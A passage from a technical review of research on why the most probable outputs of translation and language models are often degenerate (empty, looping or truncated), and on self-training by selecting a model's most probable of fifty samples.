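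The effect of sentence length supports this reading. Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search with another translation model and found empty modes for 57.7% of source sentences, again more often for longer ones. Yet the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences grew longer. The probability of each good translation fell faster, because longer sentences have more acceptable translations and the probability is split among them. Empty modes can therefore become more common with length even as the model becomes less likely to produce an empty output.

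Ambiguity matters for the same reason. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, where a sentence usually has few acceptable corrections. It found that modes were bad and large beams reduced quality in translation, but not in error correction. This counts against the idea that neural networks always have bad modes. The problem may still lie partly in the translation models, though, because the study also found that models spread probability too widely when the task is ambiguous.

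Contaminated training data could also explain empty outputs, but Shi and colleagues still got them after removing all empty sentences from the data. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, argues that generalisation itself is part of the cause. Almost every context in the training data occurs only once, so a network has to treat different contexts as similar to make predictions about new ones. Some of those contexts need different next words, and mixing them spreads probability over poor continuations. Eikema concludes that good modes are possible but should not be expected on unfamiliar inputs. The paper does not test this hypothesis experimentally.

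Changing the training objective can also help. Shi and colleagues cite 2016 work in which researchers trained a translation model to maximise its expected BLEU score, and the length problem disappeared. BLEU compares whole translations with human references, so this training corrects how the model ranks whole translations, which next-token training largely ignores.

For fine-tuning, an output's rank matters more than its low probability. Suppose the empty translation is the mode for a sentence, with a probability of one in 7,600. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples would return it 0.65% of the time. By the earlier formula for repeated rounds, which assumes an exact fit, that share would rise to 28% after a second round and nearly 100% after a third. The empty output therefore dominates one round sooner than in the one-in-a-million example. None of these translation studies trained a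 model this way, but the calculation starts from a measured probability.

A more probable translation can still be better. Beam search outputs beat random samples in most of Eikema and Aziz's tests, and they cite a 2018 study by Ott and colleagues in which quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell. It is hard to know where that point lies for a given model and input.

### Translation with large language models

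Large language models are now widely used for translation, and several studies have tested them with modest beam widths. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited the challenges that Koehn and Knowles listed, using versions of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned to translate German into English. Wider beams raised BLEU but barely changed COMET, a score from a neural network trained to judge whether a translation preserves the meaning. A beam of 5 reached 41.6 BLEU and 83.9 COMET, compared with 39.2 and 83.5 for sampling at a temperature of 0.1. The paper concludes that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models.

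*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) also found that a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling at temperature 0.7. The comparison included TowerInstruct-7B, a language model tuned for translation, and a fine-tuned Llama 3. This supports moderate search over random sampling, but it is little evidence for or against the curse, since several of the 2016 systems also improved up to a beam of 5 or more.

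In the broadest recent comparison by number of languages, *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated 997 English sentences into 124 languages with NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model, at beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The widest beam improved translation for roughly half of the languages. The researchers stopped at 7 because of the earlier findings about very wide beams.

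They also measured how much translations into each language gained in probability and quality between widths 1 and 7, this time from seven source languages into 52 target languages. Features such as the amount of available text, word order and the variety of word forms explained 53% of the variation in the probability gain but only 9% in the quality gain.

For Tower+ 9B, a newer language model tuned for translation, Hirak and colleagues found larger probability gains in languages that its translation training did not officially cover. They did not report how its translation quality changed with beam width, so the result shows where a narrow beam misses higher-probability translations, but not whether those translations are better.

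Other tests suggest that wider beams can still do harm, though the output may be in the wrong language rather than missing text. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) tested a multilingual system on German-to-French and Czech-to-German translation. As the beam widened, more outputs were in the wrong language and BLEU dropped significantly. In French-to-German translation, the outputs that stayed in the source language were mostly near-copies of the input, which a check for short or empty text would not catch.

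A wider beam also hurt Command R, a general-purpose language model from Cohere, when researchers asked it to reply in a language other than that of the prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports that, for languages outside the Indo-European family, the share of replies in the correct language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam of 10. Widening the beam made little difference when the prompt and reply were in the same language. This was not a translation test, but it shows that a beam of only 10 can degrade a large language model's output.

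None of these studies used exact search or beams in the hundreds on a large-model translator, so they don't show whether its most probable translation is usually good. The closest exact-search evidence comes from instruction following. Yoshida and colleagues found that the original LLaMA model's most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of prompts, and that of two versions tuned to follow instructions was also often empty. *Making the Most of your Model* adds that the tuned versions' most probable replies were usually of high quality when they were not empty, and that empty ones were more common for open-ended requests. Translation is less open-ended than many such requests, so large-model translators may do better, but good results with a beam of 5 or 7 cannot establish that.

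## Open-ended text and its most probable strings

A translation has to match its source, which limits the number of good versions. A story can continue in far more ways, so by the earlier counting argument a bad text should more easily outrank the good ones in probability. Experiments on open-ended text have found such texts since 2019. Many repeated the same words in a loop, which a check for empty or short output would miss.

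### Repetition under beam search

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, trained on web pages to continue text. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding rule by giving the model the first 1 to 40 tokens of a page and having it write up to 200 more.

In one example, the prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a beam of 32 produced the start of a sensible sentence about a published study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Ancestral sampling produced text that drifted into nonsense about cattle. With a beam of 64 or more, both GPT-2 Large and a model twice its size stopped immediately, so the output was again empty.

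The researchers counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token. The table shows their perplexities converted back into nats per token.

| Text | Average surprisal per token | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 16 | 0.39 nats | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 0.41 nats | 73.7% |
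| Top-k, k = 40 | 1.93 nats | 0.8% |
| Human | 2.52 nats | 0.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 2.57 nats | 0.4% |
| Ancestral sampling | 3.12 nats | 0.2% |

At these averages, 200 tokens of human text have a log-probability of about −503, compared with about −78 for 200 tokens from beam search. Wider beams produced repetitive loops less often, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to the shorter passages those beams generated.

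Loops score well because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated in the context. The researchers found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Each new copy therefore lowers the total log-probability by less than the one before.

The table also shows that human text was 0.6 nats per token more probable than the model's random samples. A rule that favours probable text would therefore move GPT-2's output towards human text at first, and later past it towards loops.

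Holtzman and colleagues argued that search errors could not explain the loops, since the model gave human text a far lower probability than the text beam search had already found. They conjectured that good writing is inherently not the most probable writing, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep using words that are hard to predict. If so, larger models trained on next-token prediction would be unlikely to solve the problem.

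### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured quality across the whole range of probabilities, rather than only comparing beam search with human text. They used the same size of GPT-2 and had it continue the first 20 words of news articles by exactly 30 tokens, so length could not affect the results. From a large pool of continuations, they picked 100 that covered a wide range of log-probabilities. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate these on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality", then averaged the ratings over groups of five texts with similar log-probabilities.

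Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, or about −1.9 nats per token, and then fell. The researchers called this the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 discussed the team's players, while one with −14 finished the sentence and then copied the prompt. A continuation of a different prompt, with a log-probability of −229, consisted of garbled names and characters.

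Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples lay beyond the turning point, so for almost everything the model was likely to write, more probable text was better on average. Under the earlier formula for best-of-n, the most probable of 50 samples would lie beyond the turning point at most 22% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). Many of those texts would still be good, since quality is near its peak just past that point. But after a second round, nearly every selected text would lie beyond the turning point.

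These figures apply to all prompts only if the turning point is the same for each, which is doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues looked at prompts separately, a cutoff at −58.09 removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. Where it removed nearly half, the samples that remained were the worse ones. A predictable prompt raises the probability of both good and bad continuations. The evidence for the curve is also fairly thin. It comes from 100 texts, and raters in the same project agreed only weakly about which of two texts was better (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

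The researchers then tried to use the rising part of the curve. Their method, selective sampling, draws whole texts, discards any with a log-probability above −58.09, and accepts each of the others with a chance that increases with its probability. The accepted texts follow a power distribution with the most probable texts cut off. This should have worked well if the trap were the only problem with probable text.

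It did worse than temperature, top-k and top-p sampling in a comparison with nearly 10,000 texts and more than 38,000 paired ratings. In another test, raters comparing pairs of texts with equal log-probabilities clearly preferred those sampled at temperature 0.7 to ordinary random samples. Readers therefore notice something that the probability of a whole text doesn't measure. This may be because a text with one absurd token can still have a high total probability if its other 29 tokens are very predictable, whereas a low temperature makes absurd tokens rare at every step.

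### Information close to the entropy

Meister and colleagues called the rise and fall the probability-quality paradox and proposed an explanation for it. They argued that people use language to pass on information, and that text is hard to process when it carries too much and dull when it carries too little. Text that seems human should therefore carry about as much information as human text does on average. They estimated this average by the entropy of a model trained on human text.

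They tested this on stories written by a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium and news summaries written by a fine-tuned BART. They generated texts with ancestral sampling and six other decoding methods, including greedy decoding and beam search. They also estimated the entropy for each prompt or article from 100 random samples. Five people scored each text from 0 to 7, with 200 texts per method and task. The raters judged stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy.

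The surprisal of human texts and of the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy. The worst-rated texts tended to have much lower surprisal, meaning they were too probable. The pattern was the same when surprisal was divided by text length. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average scores than texts outside that range (p < 0.001). The paper plots the two sets of scores but doesn't give the difference between their means, so the size of the effect is unclear.

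The test covers only one side of the hypothesis well. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the chosen range, because most of the decoding methods favour probable text. The texts more probable than that range came disproportionately from methods such as greedy decoding and beam search, which tend to produce loops and bland wording. Raters may have disliked those faults regardless of the texts' total surprisal. The experiment therefore cannot show that moving a text's surprisal closer to the entropy would improve the text.

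The two studies also suggest different places for the peak. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, text at the peak was more probable than over 99.5% of random samples, whereas a peak near the entropy would fall in the middle of the samples. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap. GPT-2 Large's random samples were less probable than human text, so text about as probable as human writing would already have been unusually probable for that model. The fine-tuned story model may have matched its data better.

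If the best text is among the most probable 0.5% of samples, best-of-n that picks the most probable of 50 is close to ideal. If the best text is in the middle of the probability ranking, the same method picks text that is too probable. Neither study had people rate a batch of random samples from one prompt, ranked by probability, which would show where quality peaks for that prompt.

### Exact modes of story and instruction models

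Beam search may miss the mode, so Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on open-ended tasks. One model was a small GPT-2 fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The others, LLaMA-7B and its two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, answered 1,000 requests from a public collection.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty output |
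|---|---|---|
| Story GPT-2 | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

The story model gave empty outputs about four times the probability that LLaMA did, but its most probable output was empty less often. A single closing sentence has fewer good versions than a full reply, so the best version gets a larger share of the probability.

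LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions. For example, its most probable reply to a question asking for the name of Google's email service was "Gmail". Alpaca and Guanaco also answered some broader requests, but both had an empty mode for a question about how to start explaining mathematics to children.

Some of the non-empty modes were degenerate too. Alpaca's mode was the placeholder "nooutput" for 46 requests. Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. For example, its most probable reply to "How should I learn guitar?" was "guitar". When the prompt was a message asking children to keep the cats away from a new puppy, LLaMA's mode repeated the message word for word.

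Other modes looked normal but were wrong. Guanaco's most probable answer to whether Daft Punk was still together was "Yes, they are", although the band had split up in 2021. Alpaca's list of seven exotic fruits included durian and mangosteen twice each. A filter that removes empty or copied text would keep both replies.

The contamination argument, in which rare noise in the training data outranks many good texts, explains why tuning reduced the problem without removing it. If the only bad text is the empty reply, and it has the probability LLaMA gives it, 1.1 in 10,000, it becomes the mode once there are more than about 9,000 equally likely good replies. A reply with only four places where any of ten wordings would do already has 10,000 versions.

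Guanaco's rate is 44 times lower, which raises the threshold to about 400,000 good replies. A reply with six such places has a million versions, which is still above the threshold. Lowering the probability of a bad text by a constant factor therefore extends protection only to replies that are slightly longer or more varied.

### Modes of a fixed length

If a few bad texts merely outrank a large number of good ones, removing the bad texts should leave a good one as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a given length. The search took so much computation that they stopped at 12 tokens.

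In one story, Sarah loves the night sky, gets a telescope from her father and goes out every night to use it. These were the story model's most probable endings at several lengths.

| Length in tokens | Log-probability | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.79 | (empty) |
| 5 | −9.14 | Sarah loved astronomy! |
| 6 | −7.97 | Sarah never looked back. |
| 8 | −9.38 | Now, Sarah is an astronomer. |
| 12 | −8.91 | Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky. |

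The empty ending was only about 20% more probable than "Sarah never looked back." For ten randomly chosen stories, the researchers printed the modes at three lengths, and all 30 were grammatical and relevant. The translation model gave similar results when the length limit allowed a full sentence. BLEURT, a neural measure of translation quality, rose from 27.7 for the unrestricted modes to 47.9 for modes of 12 tokens.

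There were exceptions. The most probable 10-token translation of a sentence about the possible sale of a steel plant was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", an unrelated diplomatic title. It is presumably a stock phrase from the training data that becomes the mode when the length limit is too short for a proper translation.

Twelve tokens is also too short to test for the loops that GPT-2 produced in passages of up to 200 tokens. Fixing the length would not exclude loops, because a loop can be as long as a normal passage. It would not exclude copying either. Yoshida and colleagues point out that if a translation model copies its input one time in a billion, the copy will still be its most probable output once sentences are long enough.

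For LLaMA, which had several kinds of bad mode, they instead trained a classifier to predict from a partial reply whether a reward model would rate the finished one as good. They then added the logarithm of that probability to the beam search score. On 248 requests with a beam of 5, human raters preferred the guided replies 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time; the rest were ties. This suggests that LLaMA gave some good replies fairly high probability, but that finding them took outside judgement.

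### Tests on newer models

Later instruction-tuned models have had more training on complete, useful replies, which could change how probability relates to quality. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), Tan, Valvoda and colleagues studied a version of Llama 2 7B tuned with reinforcement learning to be helpful. They generated 50,000 replies with 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They scored each reply's quality with the reward model used in the reinforcement learning, and measured its probability under the model as it was before that training.

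More probable replies tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But when the researchers compared averages over large sets of replies, the correlation was −0.93. Replies generated at lower temperatures were more probable on average and had lower average rewards.

Their explanation starts from the ideal result of this kind of training, which multiplies each reply's original probability p(y) by exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly the reward counts. The new log-probability is therefore log p(y) + r(y)/β, minus a constant. Its average over a large set of samples stays close to the negative of the entropy, which is fixed, so if the average of log p rises, the average reward has to fall.

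The correlation for individual replies is the better guide to best-of-n, which chooses among individual replies. However, it pools replies to different prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts are easy. The correlation of −0.93 across fine-tuning sets is also less informative than it looks, because Tan and colleagues obtained thousands of sets by resampling from the same 25 combinations. It is still evidence that a whole fine-tuning set can become more probable and less useful at the same time.

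Loops have returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available reasoning models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little.

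Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. In one case, the researchers had the teacher greedily continue the small model's text from just before a loop, and the teacher made progress without looping.

Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning can produce this. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, it gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30%. Under greedy decoding, the teacher would take the correct step, but the student restates the fact, possibly again and again. A higher temperature breaks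 the loop, but the student still gives the correct step too little probability, so its responses stay longer than necessary.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, found that probable wording still differs from human wording in newer models. At about 100,000 positions in Wikipedia text, they compared the human writers' choices with those of common sampling methods applied to Qwen3-8B. The sampling methods chose one of the two most probable tokens much more often than the human writers did. This result is about single tokens, and does not show that the model's most probable texts are bad.

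Greedy decoding remains common despite these problems. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that Google used greedy decoding in a report on its Gemini models. It may do little harm when the answer is short and factual.

### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have blamed bad modes on errors in the models, on contaminated training data, and on something inherently wrong with the most probable text. Some commonly cited evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. For example, bad modes are more common for open-ended requests, but that would happen whether noisy data or a badly fitted network gave the empty reply its extra probability.

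The story model gives clearer evidence of model error. Its fine-tuning data were clean, yet more than a quarter of its modes were empty. Yoshida and colleagues, who proposed the contamination argument, accept that model error caused this. They suggest that fine-tuning had not fully replaced what GPT-2 had learned earlier about when to end a text. OpenThinker3 also loops more often than its teacher, which points to model error because a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher.

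Translation experiments by Ott and colleagues in 2018 directly support the contamination explanation. Adding training examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source made wide beams reduce translation quality more, and training on a smaller, carefully checked dataset avoided the problem. Alpaca's "nooutput" replies look like the same kind of fault, since the model probably learned the placeholder from its training data.

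Ordinary repetition in the data may also matter. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and repetitive output. Making the model ignore some repeated words during training greatly reduced the loops. This differs from the contamination argument because good human writing also contains repetition.

The case for an inherent fault is weaker, at least as a general claim. Aboulalaâ argues that text that is as predictable as possible at every step carries almost no information. That may be a serious defect in a story, but "Gmail" is a good answer even when it is easy to predict. The good modes of fixed length are also evidence against a general fault, which should have produced other bad texts once the empty ones were excluded. Larger reasoning models also loop less on contest mathematics, contrary to what Holtzman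 and colleagues' conjecture would suggest, although that task is very different from storytelling.

The conjecture remains open for long stories and articles. Exact search has covered only short endings for these texts, and a long repetitive loop could be more probable than any good passage, even under a well-trained model.

The result of a single round of best-of-n depends only on how probable the bad texts are and where they rank, not on their cause. The cause does affect what further training can fix. Training on complete replies made empty replies much less probable in Alpaca and Guanaco, but Alpaca's data probably also introduced a new bad mode.

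## Fine-tuning on the most probable of fifty samples

Most of the experiments so far changed only how researchers decode from a model. Huang and colleagues also trained the model on texts selected solely by its own log-probability. They call the procedure SFT-Sharpening, after supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for training on example replies. For each prompt, they drew 50 replies from the original model at temperature 1 and fine-tuned it on the most probable one, without checking whether any of the replies were correct.

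The score is a plain sum over tokens, so a short reply has the same advantage here as in translation.

### Sharpened models and coverage

The theory concerns how many samples the procedure needs before the trained model reliably writes the original model's most probable reply. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives that reply a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the trained model would write the original's most probable reply at least 60% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. A much smaller δ gains little, because once a text has more than half of the total probability, each of its tokens also has more than half at its own step, so greedy decoding will find it.

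If the mode has probability p, it appears once in 1/p samples on average, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p samples. The coverage coefficient is the average of 1/p over prompts. When p is 0.95, 1/p is barely above 1. For a 100-token mode with a surprisal of 0.1 nats per token, 1/p is about 22,000, so a 95% chance of seeing the mode takes about 66,000 samples. For a 200-token mode with the same surprisal per token, it takes about 1.5 billion.

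A few hard prompts can dominate this average. If the mode has probability 0.5 for half of the prompts and one in a million for the other half, the coefficient is about 500,000, even though the first half need only a handful of samples.

The number of samples per prompt must grow in proportion to the coefficient divided by ε. Suppose the coefficient is 100 and the developer accepts failure on 10% of prompts. Because 1/p averages 100, it can exceed 1,000 on at most a tenth of prompts. On the rest, about 3,000 samples per prompt will usually include the mode. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples replies and computes their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient.

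Their adaptive version wastes fewer samples on easy prompts. It stops after k draws if the best reply found has a probability of at least μ/k, where μ is a constant the developer sets. With μ = 3, it stops after 6 draws if the best reply has probability 0.5, but continues to 3,000 if the best has probability 0.001. By then, any more probable reply would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing.

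The proofs depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the network can represent the distribution of selected replies, but Huang and colleagues construct a simple two-token model whose sharpened version no model of the same design can express. The second, which they acknowledge as a tacit assumption, is that the most probable reply is a good one. The proofs concern how to reach the most probable reply, and would apply equally to a model whose most probable reply is empty.

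Huang and colleagues suggest that coverage may be good in practice, because other researchers have found that models often produce a good reply within a moderate number of samples. But a correct answer can be worded in thousands of ways, so it can be easy to sample one even when the single most probable wording almost never appears.

Fifty samples have a 95% chance of including the model's most probable output only if that output has a probability of at least 6%. Few worked solutions of a hundred tokens or more are likely to be that probable, so the experiments mostly test a preference for the top 2% of samples by probability.

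### Selection without training

Before training anything, Huang and colleagues measured how often the most probable of 50 replies was correct. They used seven models, including four from Microsoft's small Phi family, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six tasks were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), ProntoQA (true-or-false logic puzzles) and multiple-choice questions in college biology, physics and chemistry. They took up to 256 questions per task, showed the model one worked example, and capped replies at 512 tokens.

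Selecting the most probable of 50 samples beat taking a single random sample for every model on every task. It beat greedy decoding only in some cases, though every model improved on at least one task, and at least one model improved on every task. Greedy decoding is the stronger baseline because it also avoids improbable tokens and needs one reply instead of 50.

Correct replies also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. The paper plots the two groups separately for four model-task pairs, and the difference is visible in these plots, though doubtful for ProntoQA.

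Accuracy and log-probability usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples, so the method needs less compute than fifty samples would take. The levelling off doesn't show that the samples had reached the mode, because the largest of n draws rises slowly as n grows. If log-probabilities followed a bell curve, the best of 10 would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 50 only 2.2, however far away the mode was.

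### Weak models and skipped reasoning

In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, and Huang and colleagues found two causes. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did poorly on the task to begin with, and their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, selection favoured short replies that left out the reasoning, and models do better on GSM8K when they write out their working before answering.

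Suppose 99% of a model's replies to a word problem are worked solutions, all with log-probabilities below −10. The other 1% give only a number, with ten different numbers equally likely. Each bare answer then has a probability of 0.001, or a log-probability of −6.9, so it outranks every worked solution. At least one bare answer appears among 50 samples about 40% of the time, so selecting the most probable sample raises the share of bare answers from 1% to about 40%. Fine-tuning on the selected replies would teach the model to skip its working.

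This is a milder form of the empty translation, since the bare answer is a plausible reply and sometimes even a correct one.

Short responses are not always worse, however. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, compared ways of choosing among several responses. The shortest response was usually more accurate than a random one or the longest one, and incorrect responses tended to be much longer than correct ones. Reasoning models normally write out their working, so a short response from one probably contains an efficient solution rather than an answer with no working. A preference for short text can therefore help with these models but harm a model that sometimes answers without working through the problem.

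### Average probability and majority vote

Huang and colleagues also tried length-normalised log-probability and majority voting, two other scores that need no answer key. Majority voting extracts the final answer from each reply and chooses the most common one. Both scores generally gave larger gains over greedy decoding than the plain sum did.

Length normalisation removes most of the advantage of a bare answer. In the example above, a three-token bare answer averages −2.3 nats per token, while a 150-token solution totalling −15 nats averages −0.1.

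Majority vote corrects a different problem, which is that one answer's probability is split among many solutions. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes this as the difference between sharpening the reasoning and answer together and sharpening the answer alone. When the model scores whole texts, two solutions that reach the same answer compete, whereas a vote counts both toward that answer.

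Suppose a model can reach the right answer through 600 solutions, each with a probability of 0.1% (60% in total), and a wrong answer through 20 stock solutions, each with a probability of 1% (20% in total). The remaining replies are all different, and each has a probability below 1%. A set of 50 samples contains at least one stock solution more than 99.99% of the time, so choosing the most probable sample almost always gives the wrong answer. In a vote among the same samples, the right answer gets about 30 votes and the wrong one about 10.

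Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, so it does not work for essays. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) scores each reply by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, which does work for essays. It also combines this score with voting by ranking the N replies from most to least certain and giving (N − r + 1)^p votes to the reply ranked r, where p sets how much rank matters. This weighted vote consistently beat a plain majority vote on reasoning tasks.

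Huang and colleagues found that almost every model produced at least one correct reply among 50 samples for most questions, so a selection rule with access to the right answers could have done much better than any of these scores.

### Results of training

Huang and colleagues ran the training experiments on four model-task pairs for which selection without training had looked especially promising. They trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network and tried several settings for each pair. They then sampled from the trained model at temperature 1 and compared its accuracy with that of the original model under greedy decoding.

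| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 | 48.3 nats |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 | 1.5 nats |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% ± 1.1 | 5.6 nats |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 | 5.7 nats |

The gains in accuracy are relative. If greedy decoding solved 50% of the problems, a gain of 19.2% would bring accuracy to 59.6%. The figures are averages over three runs, using the saved version of the model that scored highest during each run. Selecting the best checkpoints and choosing promising pairs both make the results look better than a developer should expect on a new task. But the comparison is strict in one way, because it measures random samples from the trained model against the original model's greedy output.

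The gains were also uneven during training. On GSM8K, accuracy was noisy and followed log-probability much less closely than on the other tasks. Mistral-7B got worse at first and took about 90% of its training to recover. Huang and colleagues attribute this to poorly tuned settings.

The log-probability gain of 48.3 nats on MATH is surprisingly large, because greedy decoding already takes the most probable token at every step. Shorter replies probably account for part of it. At 0.2 nats per token, a reply would gain that much by being about 240 tokens shorter.

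The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini also did not fully match the accuracy of choosing the most probable of 50 replies from the original model, so training captured only part of the gain from selection. On MATH, selecting from more samples (10, then 25, then 50) modestly increased both the log-probability and the accuracy of the trained model.

### How these gains fit with bad modes

Probability was a useful guide here partly because the questions have one right answer. A model can make an arithmetic slip in many ways, each fairly improbable, like the spelling mistakes in Yoshida and colleagues' example, so choosing a probable solution removes many such slips.

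Fifty samples are also far too few to include most degenerate text. The original LLaMA model's mode was empty for most requests, but the most probable of 50 samples would typically be empty only about 0.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues ran only one round. Under the earlier formula for repeated selection, a second round would raise the same empty reply to 24% of outputs and the bare answers in the word-problem example from 40% to nearly 100%. Phi-3.5-Mini did not copy the selected data as exactly as the formula assumes, so the real change could be slower, but a good result after one round is still weak evidence about the second.

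### A follow-up with the power distribution

The closest follow-up, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026), replaces best-of-50 with a power distribution, which raises the probabilities of whole replies to the power α = 4. Tomihari and Sato drew replies from this distribution with a sampler that repeatedly rewrites parts of a reply and tends to keep the more probable version. They sampled replies to 500 MATH problems, then fine-tuned the model once on them. Sampling took more than a day for each model, while fine-tuning took less than an hour.

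The table shows their accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems.

| Model | Original, ordinary sampling | Original, power sampling | Trained, ordinary sampling | Trained, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 71.4% | 64.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 70.6% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 47.0% | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 44.9% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 45.7% |

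Training helped every model under ordinary sampling, but the two Qwen models gained far more than the others. Much of that gain was possible without training. Lowering the temperature of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 0.25 raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 68.3%, above the trained model's 64.3% under ordinary sampling. When the original and trained models were both sampled at the low temperature, which is a fairer comparison, training added 3.9 points.

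Huang and colleagues reported a 19.2% relative gain on MATH for Phi-3.5-Mini. Here the same model gained 2.1 points, a relative gain of 4.7%, measured against ordinary sampling rather than greedy decoding. The two studies differ in selection method, test questions and training settings, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the larger gain may not carry over to other set-ups.

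For Phi-3.5-Mini, too, the sets of replies with higher average probability were less accurate. Replies from power sampling averaged −0.175 nats per token under the original model and were right 51.3% of the time. The trained model's replies were more probable, at −0.118, but were right 47.0% of the time. At the low temperature they were more probable still, at −0.106, and were right 45.7% of the time.

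Tomihari and Sato derive an exact condition for when further sharpening helps. For a given prompt, the rate at which accuracy changes with α equals the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current power distribution. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this works out as

a(1 − a) × d

where a is the current accuracy and d is the average log-probability of the right replies minus that of the wrong ones. If a is 0.5 and right replies are 2 nats more probable on average, the rate is 0.5, so raising α from 1 to 1.1 adds about 5 percentage points.

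The difference d can change sign as α grows. At α = 1, most wrong replies may be long solutions containing an improbable mistake, so the right replies are more probable on average. Raising α removes these long wrong replies first, leaving a growing share of highly probable ones, such as bare answers. Once the remaining wrong replies are more probable on average than the right ones, further sharpening lowers accuracy. The formula therefore allows for the rise and fall that Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues saw in their ratings of news continuations. It also explains why a randomly initialised network, which Tomihari and Sato included as a control, gained log-probability from power sampling but stayed at zero accuracy.

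Sampling exactly from a power distribution with α = 4 should be dangerous, because in the LessWrong example the distribution would put all but about one part in 10¹² of its probability on the odd texts. The sampler attempts only ten rewrites for each block of 192 tokens, so it may never reach them. If so, the method works partly because its search is incomplete, as Stahlberg and Byrne concluded about beam search in translation.

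Tomihari and Sato also tested the simpler rule of choosing whichever of only four samples had the highest average log-probability. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 50.8% to 68.0%, about as much as the lower temperature did, and Phi-3.5-Mini's from 44.9% to 47.6%.

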